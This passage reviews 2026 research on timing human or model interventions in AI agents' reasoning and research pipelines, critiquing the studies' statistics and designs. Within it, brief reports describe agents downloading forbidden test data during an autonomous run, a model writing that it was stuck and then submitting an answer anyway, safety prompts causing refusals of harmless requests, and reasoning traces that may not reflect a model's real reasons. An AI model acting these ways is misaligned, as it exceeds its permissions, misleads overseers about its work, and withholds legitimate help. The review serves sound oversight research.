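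Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning worked best. In a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the same kind of sentence had less effect in the middle or near the end. The paper suggests that a model becomes harder to redirect after it has reasoned in the wrong direction for a while. This is some evidence for intervening early, but it covers only general reminders that someone could write before the model began.

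Longer, more detailed safety instructions inserted into the model's reasoning made it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In 2025, most companies that sold closed models did not let users write into the reasoning trace, so scientists who used those models had to send their corrections as ordinary messages.

### Pausing at natural stopping points

*Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to choose when to interrupt the model and a limit on the number of interruptions. Its method, Think-with-Me, pauses the model when it writes a transition word such as "wait" or "but", because these words usually mark the end of one piece of reasoning and the start of a check or a new attempt. An evaluator then judges whether the reasoning so far is sound and whether it has reached an answer. This verdict determines whether the model should continue, stop, refine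 its work or change direction. After ten rounds of feedback, the program forces the model to answer.

Telling the model to stop can be as useful as correcting it. Wang and colleagues found that when a model kept reasoning after a transition word, its accuracy rose if it had not yet reached the right answer but fell if it had. Extra checking sometimes led the model to abandon a correct solution.

In most of the experiments, another language model served as the evaluator. Wang and colleagues also trained the main model, which had seven billion parameters, to act on feedback. The table shows how accurate it was with different stopping points on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2024) and one of programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The top row shows the original model without this training or feedback.

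| When the model paused | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84.1% | 40.0% | 22.3% |
| After every sentence | 82.4% | 51.1% | 15.4% |
| Every 256 tokens | 80.0% | 38.3% | 25.1% |
| At paragraph breaks | 86.6% | 56.4% | 29.1% |
| At transition words | 90.6% | 73.9% | 34.9% |

Pausing after every sentence or every 256 tokens sometimes gave worse results than never pausing. Wang and colleagues explain that the evaluator was often judging an unfinished thought at these pauses. This suggests that experts should wait until a step is finished before commenting on it.

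However, the table isolates the effect of the stopping point less well than it appears to. The limit was ten interventions for transition words but 1,000 for the other methods, so frequency changed along with position. Training had also used pauses at transition words, which may have favoured them. The comparison never varied the limit for transition words alone, so it gives no evidence that ten is the right number. The model received feedback less than once on average on the easiest problems and about five times on AIME 2025, a harder set, where roughly a quarter of the runs reached the limit.

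When Wang and colleagues gave feedback to the original model, which lacked the special training, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.1% to 75.2%, although its programming improved. The trained model solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems when it received the full set of verdicts, but only 44% when the verdicts were limited to "complete" and "incomplete". A team that adds a comment box to an agent therefore cannot assume that the agent will use the comments well.

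The paper gives the method's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 65.22% in one place and 29.90% in another, with the same average trace length. The mathematics and programming results are therefore better evidence, but they have little direct bearing on scientific judgement.

*Metacognitive Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to research in a system called Columbus-1. A model trained on a dataset of scientific judgements monitors planning and exploration, and adds strategic suggestions to the main model's context as a scientist might. The main model can also consult human experts. The paper applies Columbus-1 to two research problems and describes the results as an early glimpse. They therefore don't yet show when such a suggestion is worth making.

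### How models respond to changed steps

An expert's interjection can be wrong, unclear or irrelevant. The broadest test of what happens then comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces from nine open models, changed each trace at one of five positions and let the same model continue. The problems covered mathematics, science and logic, and every model had solved all of them beforehand. There were seven kinds of change:

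- *Harmless:* a correct step written by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- *Irrelevant:* random characters scattered through a step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- *Misleading:* a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

The changes came about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the trace. For each change, the model produced eight continuations, and von Recum and colleagues counted the model as having recovered if at least five reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time. Larger models generally did better, and early changes reduced accuracy more than late ones.

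Von Recum and colleagues also tested repeated errors on the logic problems, inserting up to five wrong steps with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The two strongest models still answered about 99% of the problems correctly after five wrong steps. A seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94% after one wrong step to 85% after five, and the smallest model's fell from 63% to 46%.

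Recovery made the traces longer. A wrong step added between 9% and 32% to the length for eight of the nine models, and almost 400% for the ninth. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the traces more, by at least 50% for every model and over 600% for two. Averaged over all the models, a wrong step added 41% when it came a tenth of the way through and 68% when it came near the end. Late errors therefore took more computing to correct, although early ones were more likely to spoil the answer. For a long-running agent, an irrelevant remark from an expert could waste a lot of computing even if the final answer stays correct.

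Models often recovered by expressing doubt straight after the inserted text, for example with "Wait, no". Doubt usually returned to normal within about five sentences. To test whether doubt helped, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. When the change was unrelated text early in the trace, the added word raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. After a wrong step, it raised the rate by less than one point, perhaps because most models already recovered from wrong steps.

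The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although it was meant to preserve the content. It removed much of the hesitation from the trace, and the model then continued in the same confident style. Its expressions of doubt fell to half the normal level, and for several models an early paraphrase shortened the reasoning by about 60%. Lost content may explain part of the drop, since in a check of 100 paraphrases per subject, between 2% and 8% were judged not equivalent to the original. Still, the result is a reason not to tidy up an agent's trace and ask it to continue from the cleaner version. Adding a comment and leaving the original text alone looks safer.

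### Bad advice and good advice

These results suggest that a model may repair the error when an expert inserts a wrong step into a sound argument, so the wrong step may only make the argument longer. This would lower *f*, the chance that the expert spoils a correct step, in the rule for a single decision point.

There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The models in the experiment had already solved every problem, whereas a scientist usually consults an agent about something nobody has solved. The wrong steps also appeared as the model's own writing. An agent may treat a message from its user as an instruction, which models are trained extensively to follow, so it could accept an error from an expert that it would have rejected in its own trace.

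The same resistance could lead a model to reject a good correction. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step from another model, doubt still rose, though less than after other insertions. In one example, the model expressed doubt about the step, then checked and accepted it. But its argument was already correct, so the new step fitted. If the argument had already gone wrong, a correct step would have contradicted it, and the model might have rejected the step as a mistake.

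This is an inference, because every trace in the experiment started out correct. A direct test would start with wrong traces, insert the right step at different points and count how often the model adopts it. In the Thinking Intervention experiments, late reminders had a weaker effect, which is consistent with growing resistance, but those reminders were about safety and are a poor substitute for factual corrections.

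If models do resist corrections, *d* in the rule has to be the chance that the expert catches the error and the model accepts the correction. In the earlier example, an expert caught 70% of errors and spoiled 5% of correct steps. Suppose the model accepts 80% of good corrections and repairs half of the bad ones, so that *d* falls to 56% and *f* to 2.5%. The threshold for the early step falls only from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the one for the late step stays at about 30%. But when the agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking the early step saves 1.5 hours on average instead of 1.85. Resistance to corrections may therefore make each intervention less valuable while leaving the best times to intervene almost unchanged.

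An expert's correction may also work better if it points to the faulty step than if it only says that the conclusion looks wrong. Von Recum and colleagues describe earlier research in which models without reasoning training could fix an error when told where it was, but had trouble finding it. Reasoning models are better at finding errors, but their success varies by task. One of the strongest open models the team tested located the first error in 95% of traces about tracking shuffled objects, but in only 53% of those about sorting words.

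### Whether the trace gives the real reasons

An expert who corrects a reasoning trace assumes that it is *faithful*, meaning that it contains the real reasons for the decision. Studies in 2025 found that a model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another that sounds plausible. A chemist might then correct the stated reason for choosing a compound while the real reason still influences the choice.

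The 2026 results show that the written text affects the answer, since paraphrasing it reduced accuracy. High recovery rates are harder to interpret. A model that still answers correctly after five wrong steps may have detected and rejected each one, as its expressions of doubt suggest. Or it may not have needed those steps to reach the answer, in which case correcting them would achieve little.

With CLIO, a model processes the reasoning further before the scientist sees it, by extracting a graph and summarising it. The pooled version also uses the graph to produce the answer, so the graph is more likely than a summary written afterwards to show what the answer depends on. Cheng and colleagues report that CLIO's reasoning resembled human-written explanations more closely than GPT-4.1's did, but a trace can resemble a good human explanation without being the basis of the answer.

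Because CLIO can run again from a chosen point, a scientist could test a belief by repeating the run several times with and without it. If the answers hardly differ, the belief probably had little influence, and the scientist should look elsewhere for the source of an error. This would use more computing but little of their time.

### What only people can show

All of these experiments use interventions written beforehand. They can measure whether a model uses a correction, but a working expert must first notice the problem, understand it and know the right answer. A program inserts a prepared sentence instantly, and does it as well on the thousandth trace as on the first. The problems also have known answers and take minutes to solve, so a late correction never means a lost sample or a wasted week of laboratory work.

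Wang and colleagues also ran a small version of their experiment with people. Five computer-science graduate students replaced the model as evaluator for 90 samples from each set of problems, using buttons to give their verdicts. Accuracy was similar: 90% with the students and 92% with the model on MATH-500, and 61% and 56% on AIME 2025. On AIME 2025, the students intervened about six times per problem and spent a minute in total on feedback, while the model took another 54 seconds to write its reasoning. They therefore had under two minutes to follow around 2,000 tokens of mathematics, perhaps 1,500 words, which would mean reading at about three times the usual speed. They may have been skimming for an answer. Skimming is enough to tell a model to stop, but it would rarely reveal a faulty assumption in a long analysis.

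## Tests with scripted experts: comparing schedules of intervention

The experiments on reasoning traces used problems that a model can finish in minutes. To learn when an expert should step into a whole research project, researchers have to run the same project many times and change only when the expert steps in. A live expert would remember the earlier runs and tire of repeating them. *AutoResearchClaw* avoided this by using a scripted expert on seven schedules.

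### Seven schedules on ten topics

Their pipeline takes a machine-learning project through 23 stages, from setting a goal to checking the citations in the finished paper. They ran it on ten topics under each schedule, for a total of 70 runs. At any given stage, the expert's input was meant to be the same on every schedule that covered it. A run counted as valid if it produced a usable paper. Each usable paper received a score from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 was enough for acceptance.

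| Schedule | Where the expert steps in | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Early only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experimental design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
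| Three checkpoints | Literature screening, experimental design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Targeted | All six stages of the early and late schedules | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | Between phases of the project | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | All 23 stages | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

The researchers give acceptance as a share of the valid papers, and the last column converts it into a count. The targeted schedule, which they call CoPilot, produced the best papers with about a quarter as many interventions as approval at every stage. More intervention did not always improve the results, since eight stops at phase boundaries did slightly worse than three checkpoints. The researchers think this supports stepping in at a few important decision points.

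Three of the schedules had three interventions each, at different times. Putting all three before the experiment led to three accepted papers, and so did putting all three after it. Putting two before and one after led to five. The difference is small, but it suggests that an expert with little time should spread that time over the project.

### What early and late input fixed

Early input mostly made the experiments feasible. On one topic, the agent had planned to test 240 combinations of settings. The scripted expert cut these to 60, which the computing budget could cover, and specified suitable statistical tests. Yet early input alone raised mean quality by only a quarter of a point over full autonomy. The researchers explain that a sound plan does not stop the agent from claiming too much when it writes the paper.

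Late input corrected those claims. The expert checked that the conclusions matched the measurements and that the paper stated its scope accurately. This schedule produced some of the strongest individual papers, but four of its ten runs produced no valid paper. Across all the schedules, 13 runs failed in this way. Eleven of them stopped just before drafting, because the pipeline does not draft a paper without usable measurements, and an expert who arrives at the analysis stage can't supply missing ones. Some runs lacked a software package or could not load a dataset, and others had plans too ambitious for the budget.

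Early input added 0.25 points to mean quality and late input added 1.05, but the targeted schedule, which combined them, added 3.24. This makes sense if a good paper needs both a feasible experiment and claims that fit the data. If so, *L* in the rule for a single decision point would depend on whether an expert also steps in elsewhere, and a design review would be worth more to a team that also plans to review the claims.

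### A failure that stopped nothing

In one topic described in detail, the agent had to find out which version of cross-validation works best for choosing a model when data are scarce. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly training it on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest.

The autonomous run planned to compare eight versions, but could not because every one produced exactly zero bias and zero variance. An automatic check warned that the results were identical, but the pipeline continued and wrote a complete paper. Its safeguard against invented numbers had no effect because the zeros were real measurements. The paper scored 4, too low for acceptance, but the score came only after the pipeline had finished the work.

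On the targeted schedule, the scripted expert told the agent to confirm that the versions gave different results, check that the slowest one fitted the time budget, and claim only what the logs supported. The agent compared nine procedures and found differences between them, and the run scored 8.

An expert may not have been necessary to prevent this failure. The pipeline had already detected the problem, and its warning could have automatically stopped the run or triggered a pause request. The script also included exactly the check that the autonomous run needed. If the script's writers had already seen such a failure, they had an advantage over a scientist new to the project. The case is good evidence that the right question at the right stage can rescue an experiment, but weak evidence that a live expert would think to ask it.

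### How much the comparison proves

The acceptance rates of 87.5% and 50% represent small counts, seven papers and five. If the targeted schedule and approval at every stage were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least two papers about 65% of the time. The gap between the targeted schedule and full autonomy, seven papers against two, would arise by chance about 7% of the time. These figures are rough because they treat the runs as independent, although every schedule used the same topics.

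The quality averages also exclude failed runs. If each failed run received the lowest score, 1, the targeted schedule's mean would fall from 7.27 to about 6.0, and its lead over the schedule with approval at every stage would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.8. On matched topics the lead was 2.16 points, so the targeted papers seem better when the pipeline finishes them. The 0.8-point lead is more relevant to someone choosing a schedule without knowing whether the run will finish.

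The table also suggests how much chance affects the results. Full autonomy and the late schedule are identical until the analysis stage, and most failures came from problems that arose before it, yet full autonomy produced eight valid papers and the late schedule six. Late input may have stopped a run or two that would otherwise have continued, but chance is the simpler explanation. The targeted schedule and approval at every stage also differ by only two papers, so chance could explain that difference too.

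The result for approval at every stage is odd in another way. If the script gave the same input at a given stage under either schedule, this schedule included all six targeted interventions and 17 more, most of them plain approvals. The researchers suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but it is unclear why telling an agent to proceed would lower quality by two points. The targeted schedule may have included richer input, since its mode is designed for closer collaboration. Because a script cannot tire, the experiment is not evidence that frequent requests wear out an expert's judgement.

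Another weakness is that the paper names no independent scorer for the 1-to-10 scale. In the cross-validation case, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20. If the other scores also came from this check, the pipeline graded its own papers. On four of the schedules, the scripted expert also gave input at that stage.

A separate comparison with better-documented scoring found a much smaller benefit. Two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis on 25 topics against written criteria, and human experts graded a subset in the same way. The targeted schedule scored 0.648, 9% higher than full autonomy at 0.596, and most of the improvement was in the analysis. In the main experiment, the gain in paper quality was 80%. The two comparisons measure different things, because this one does not cover the full paper, but the larger gain depends on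 less reliable scores.

The text and tables also differ on how often the expert stepped in. The text gives 19 interventions for the targeted schedule and 29 for approval at every stage, while the table gives 6 and 23. Extra pauses, or stages that the pipeline repeated after a failed experiment, might explain the higher numbers. If the higher numbers are right, the targeted schedule needed about two-thirds as many interventions as approval at every stage, rather than about a quarter. The text also says that only the three-checkpoint schedule produced ten valid papers, but the table shows ten for approval at every stage too. The table is probably right, because its failed runs add up to the 13 that the researchers analyse elsewhere.

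In a further test, the researchers replaced expert intervention with repetition, running each topic three times with full autonomy and keeping the best paper. Mean quality was 5.62, higher than on any schedule except the targeted one, although only three of the ten papers reached the acceptance score. A run costs about $3 to $15 in model use, so two more attempts could easily cost less than having an expert approve 23 stages. Repeating runs only works if the score used to choose the best paper is sound.

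The best-supported conclusion is that some expert input, spread across the project, is better than none. Three checkpoints produced as many accepted papers as approval at every stage, with about an eighth as many interventions. The evidence that six targeted interventions are better than three checkpoints is weaker, because it consists of two more accepted papers and scores of uncertain origin.

### SmartPause

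The six targeted stages were fixed in advance, but the schedule could also include pause requests from a mechanism called SmartPause. It estimates the pipeline's uncertainty at each stage and stops for the researcher when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold adjusts to the researcher's past decisions, so SmartPause stops more often at stages where the researcher often overrides the pipeline and lets the pipeline continue where the researcher nearly always approves.

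In the rule for a single decision point, *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong. SmartPause estimates it from past overrides, which could correct for an agent that is confident but often mistaken at a particular stage. However, an approval is good evidence only if the researcher checked the work. If a researcher approved designs without reading them, SmartPause would learn to stop asking about designs. It might then collect too few answers about that stage to correct its estimate, which is the problem Saketos and colleagues found.

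The experiment in *AutoResearchClaw* did not isolate SmartPause's effect, because the targeted schedule always combined it with the six fixed stages. The researchers removed other parts of the pipeline one at a time, including the debates between agents and the automatic repair of failed code, but only under full autonomy, when no expert was available to respond to SmartPause. Testing how the threshold adapts would also require people who vary in how carefully they approve work, instead of scripted experts.

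### An agent with a button for asking

Emami and colleagues gave a research agent based on GPT-5-mini ten tasks, each running from an idea to a finished report, under three conditions. In the first, the agent could not ask the user anything. In the second, it had a tool for asking questions and could decide when to use it, and its prompt described useful kinds of feedback and encouraged it to seek them. In the third, its instructions also required it to ask a question before every action.

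| Condition | Questions over ten tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| Tool and encouragement | 1 | 0.36 |
| Question required before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

Every question received an automatic message telling the agent to continue instead of an expert's answer, so the 92 exchanges gave the agent no information. The fall from 0.36 to 0.24 therefore suggests how much constant interruption can disrupt an agent's work, but it doesn't measure the value of good advice. Chance may also explain part of this fall, since there were only ten tasks. A single question is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.39 to 0.36, so that difference gives some idea of how much scores vary for other reasons.

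Emami and colleagues conclude that the agent could not identify when to ask. When an important resource was unavailable, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. When they forced it to ask questions, 71% were requests for an assessment of its work, 25% for guidance and only 4% for a correction. The tasks were not designed to require help, so the test cannot show how many questions the agent should have asked.

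### When missing information arrives

The tool for asking came from Gulati, Gupta and colleagues' *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). They removed a necessary or useful piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks. A scripted message then gave the agent this information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that a fully informed agent usually needed. In two further conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never received it.

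Gulati and colleagues expected the value of the information to fall as the agent committed itself to a course of action. They express this as

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the value of receiving the information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on it. If 60% of the actions already depend on a wrong guess about the goal, the correct goal is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. This assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. Information about the goal should lose value quickly, because the goal shapes nearly everything the agent does. Information about the input, such as which database to use, should lose it more slowly, because it affects fewer steps and the agent may find the answer by exploring.

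The table covers two of the three sets of tasks, one using various software tools and the other repairing code. It shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
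| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

The clearest result concerns goals in the tool-use tasks. In one example, the agent had to export data for use in a spreadsheet, but the instructions left out the file format. When the agent was told early to use CSV, a simple table format, it got the format right from the start. When the information came halfway through, two of three models had already built their work around another format and had to discard three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

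Gulati and colleagues conclude that goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work, while input information keeps its value until about halfway. The tool-use figures support the first claim better than the second. At the halfway point, goal information raised success by four percentage points and input information by three, so neither helped much. The two differed mainly at 10%, when goal information added 38 points and input information 13.

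The paper's abstract also claims that any clarification after the middle is worse than none. The code-repair results contradict this, since providing the goal at 90% still raised success by 25 points. An agent can often rewrite its code, so the assumption that it cannot undo its actions is too strict here. It fits a laboratory better, where nobody can recover a used reagent. Part of the late benefit may also be an artefact. For code tasks that a fully informed agent finished in one action, all five messages arrived at that same action, so messages counted as late came early.

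In the third set, simulated office work, the timing of information about goals had little effect, and agents failed most of the tasks even with full information. Each cell in the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little. These results are a good reason to confirm the goal before an agent starts, but they do not justify a precise deadline for questions.

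Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office work in which the agents could ask questions on their own initiative. The prompt told them that information might be missing and that they should ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task lacked some information, so asking in half of them is not obviously too much, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The quality of their questions might explain this, but so might any other difference between the models.

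### Whether agents notice what they lack

A scripted message arrives even if the agent doesn't know that something is missing. Outside an experiment, the agent has to notice the gap and ask about it, or an expert has to spot it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps and ask about them. They built three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps were missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. One database task asked about "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining "quick".

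A language model played the human expert. It gave a prepared answer if a question addressed one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. Agents could pass a task only by resolving every gap, so an agent that resolved three out of four still failed.

When given all the information, the four models passed between 86% and 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 39% and the worst passed 5%. On the programming tasks, the models passed between 67% and 85% with full information and at most 9% when they had to ask. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best results when models had to ask, 38% for databases and 12% for programming, but the gap is large either way.

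Trinh and colleagues score the questions as well as the results. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that address a gap. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The score penalises an agent for asking the expert too many questions. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 had similar precision but asked about only 23% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

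Most gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but could not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. This limits how much a team can gain from the finding that early information helps most. An agent can ask about the goal at the start, but it may not discover that a dataset has seven similar columns until it opens the file. A short exploratory phase followed by a checkpoint could let the agent ask more of these questions before it builds on its guesses.

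The models did not always ask a question when they noticed a problem. In 45% of the failures where Claude Opus 4.6 did not follow the task's requirements, it wrote in its reasoning trace that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. An expert reading the trace could have caught these cases, and perhaps a simple program could have too. The GPT models more often acted on a false belief without expressing doubt, and a pause request based on uncertainty would miss those errors.

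Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and earned a further reward for covering more of the gaps. Training improved its questions and its results on new tasks, and practice on databases also helped with programming.

The size of the penalty determines how readily such a model should ask. If we count only the reward for each question, asking increases the expected score when the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. If the penalty for an irrelevant question were 0.3 points, the threshold would be 50%. A team with one overworked expert should therefore train its agents with a larger penalty than a team whose experts have time to spare.

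The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may ask better questions. A later benchmark, *AM-Bench* (October 2026), examines how agents handle incomplete instructions across different models and the software that runs them.

### Models that interrupt too soon

If agents ask too rarely, a team could have another model watch their work and step in. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave in this role, but with a focus on teaching. A small language model played a student and solved 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A larger model played the teacher. It saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and decided after each piece whether to wait or send the one message it was allowed.

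The four teacher models stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average 18% of the way through. Two of them usually did so before seeing 100 characters, or roughly one sentence. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the solutions that would have been correct without help. Telling the teachers to step in only when truly necessary made little difference. When they could read the full solution and knew whether the answer was right, they stepped in on 54% of the problems, at a point 56% of the way through, and left nearly all the correct solutions alone.

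The early messages still improved the student's results. About 25.5% of the interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the opposite, for a net gain of 20 percentage points. With full information, the net gain rose to 30 points. But the student got 57% of the problems wrong on its own, so there was a lot to correct.

If the interventions fell evenly on right and wrong solutions, the teachers corrected about 45% of the wrong ones (*d*) and spoiled about 13% of the right ones (*f*). Suppose a corrected answer and a spoiled one count equally, and ignore the demands on the teachers' attention. Under the rule for a single decision point, stepping in then helps only when the student is wrong more than about 22% of the time. With a student who was wrong 10% of the time, the same teachers would cause a net loss of about seven correct answers per hundred problems. A monitor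 that helps a weak agent could therefore harm a strong one, unless it learns to intervene less often.

The help did not carry over to new problems. Teo and colleagues gave the student a related problem along with a record of the earlier one, including the teacher's message. Compared with having no record, accuracy fell 2 points in mathematics and 4 in debugging and rose 4 in brain teasers, but none of these changes was statistically reliable. The messages may have been too specific, since they often gave away most of the solution. The student could learn only by reading the record, so the result does not show whether a person would have learned more.

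Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models did. They stepped in 74% of the time, on average 74% of the way through, while the models stepped in 94% of the time on the same puzzles, on average 24% of the way through. People also gave away the full solution less often, in 5% of their messages compared with 14% for the models. Waiting let people see more of the student's argument before judging it, and did little harm here because the student could still change its answer at the end.

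## Experiments with human experts: when intervention improves results

Experts who supervise research face harder judgements than the people in Teo and colleagues' test, who watched a model solve brain teasers. The experts have to assess hypotheses, code and measurements that build up over days or weeks. Repeating a whole project with live experts is expensive, so these experiments are few and small. Most of them compare work done with and without an expert's input, which can show whether the input helped but not whether it would have helped more at another time.

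### Steering between rounds

The system in *DiscoveryAgent*, developed mainly at Stanford, gives the scientist a checkpoint between rounds of research. In each round, a director agent tests one hypothesis. It sends queries to other agents, which write and run code or search the literature, and it uses each answer to choose the next query. A reviewing agent periodically criticises the work. The round ends when the director judges the hypothesis sufficiently tested or reaches its query limit. The system then adds the findings, including negative ones, to a running summary.

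Before the next round, an agent proposes new hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan for testing it. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write their own. They can also attach guidance for the whole round, such as an instruction to avoid causal claims. In autonomous mode, the system skips the scientist's review and tests its own proposal.

With this arrangement, the expert makes few decisions relative to the work the agents do. An astronomer used the system to build a model that estimates the distances to galaxies. Over 16 rounds, the agents trained 190 versions of the model, or about twelve for each decision about direction. According to the paper, the arrangement reduced "approval fatigue" and left the astronomer time to consult colleagues between rounds.

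To choose the next hypothesis well, a scientist has to know what the agents have done, but a project can produce tens of thousands of lines of code. The system therefore includes an audit agent, which works outside the research and can read every version of the code and a record saved after every query. The scientist can ask it why the agents ran an analysis or which result supports a claim. During steering, the audit agent can only read the record. A version of the agent with more permissions can repeat an analysis or add a new one in a separate folder.

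### One steered run against one autonomous run

The paper's main comparison of steering with autonomy uses ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory datasets on how mutations affect proteins. The system had to build a model that predicts these effects. A machine-learning scientist with experience in protein modelling steered one run, and the system chose its own hypotheses in the other. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the measured order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the measurements.

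The steered run's model had a median correlation of 0.551 across the 217 datasets, and the autonomous run's had 0.531. The steered model did better on 134 of them (62%). The scientist had guided the agents towards learning the effects of mutations directly from laboratory measurements, while the autonomous run mostly combined scores from existing models.

A statistical test in the paper suggests that chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent difference across the datasets. This is good evidence that one model is better than the other, but much weaker evidence that steering helped, because there was only one scientist and one run of each kind. A second autonomous run might have found the better approach. The two runs also differed in their language models and research budgets, and *DiscoveryAgent* warns against crediting steering alone for the lead. Changing the language model behind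 a rival coding agent from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.6 raised its median from 0.505 to 0.530, slightly more than the gap between the steered and autonomous runs.

People also intervened in the "autonomous" run. With the help of an audit agent, the researchers discovered that the agents in this run had downloaded test data they had been told to avoid. The researchers restored the project to its state at the end of round five, blocked the known sources of the data and let the agents continue from round six. Later audits found no further access. Without these checks, the autonomous run might have used the answers to outscore the steered one, and the comparison would then have counted against steering.

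*DiscoveryAgent* also reports that its system sorted variable stars into seven types without steering. Its accuracy, averaged over the types, was 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model built on expert-designed features. This shows that an agent can do well alone when a task has a clear score. Nobody ran a steered version, so it is unknown what an expert would have added.

In three projects led by experts, the questions were more open. An economist used the system to study the cost of homeowners' insurance in Florida. The agents kept drifting towards causal claims when the economist wanted a description, and the economist corrected them repeatedly between rounds. A biologist compared the work to supervising a new graduate student. The agents carried out well-defined analyses competently but needed guidance on direction, and the biologist often had to rewrite their hypotheses to address a meaningful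 biological question.

Some corrections in the biology project came only after the rounds had ended. The agents had reported that a certain class of genes was rich in potential drug targets. When an audit agent repeated the analysis and accounted for how thoroughly databases describe each gene, most of the association disappeared, and only the link to small-molecule drugs remained. None of these three projects had an autonomous run for comparison, so they are useful evidence of what experts correct, but not of how much worse the results would have been without the experts.

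### Finding planted errors

The same paper tested whether audit agents help people find mistakes. The researchers generated a paper from an earlier stage of the autonomous protein project and planted errors in it that contradicted the code or the logs. Eight reviewers then had one hour to find as many errors as they could.

| | Paper and code only | With the saved record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
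| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper's headline claim of 14 times more errors found comes from dividing 3.50 by 0.25. The 0.25 reflects a single planted error, found by one of the four reviewers in that group. If the group had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The difference is still large, but each group had only four people. Even if every reviewer with an audit agent had outperformed every reviewer without one, a split that clean would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

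Besides the audit agent, the groups also differed in access to the saved record, which only one of them had. Some of the planted errors may have contradicted the logs but not the code, and reviewers without the record would have had no way to find those. Twenty of the 21 findings in one group and 19 of the 33 in the other matched no planted error. These are hard to interpret because some may have been real flaws that the agents themselves had introduced.

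This study suggests that an audit agent can considerably raise an expert's chance of catching an error when the expert has an hour and a lot of code to check. That chance is part of *d* in the rule for a single decision point. The study does not provide evidence about timing, because everyone reviewed a finished paper.

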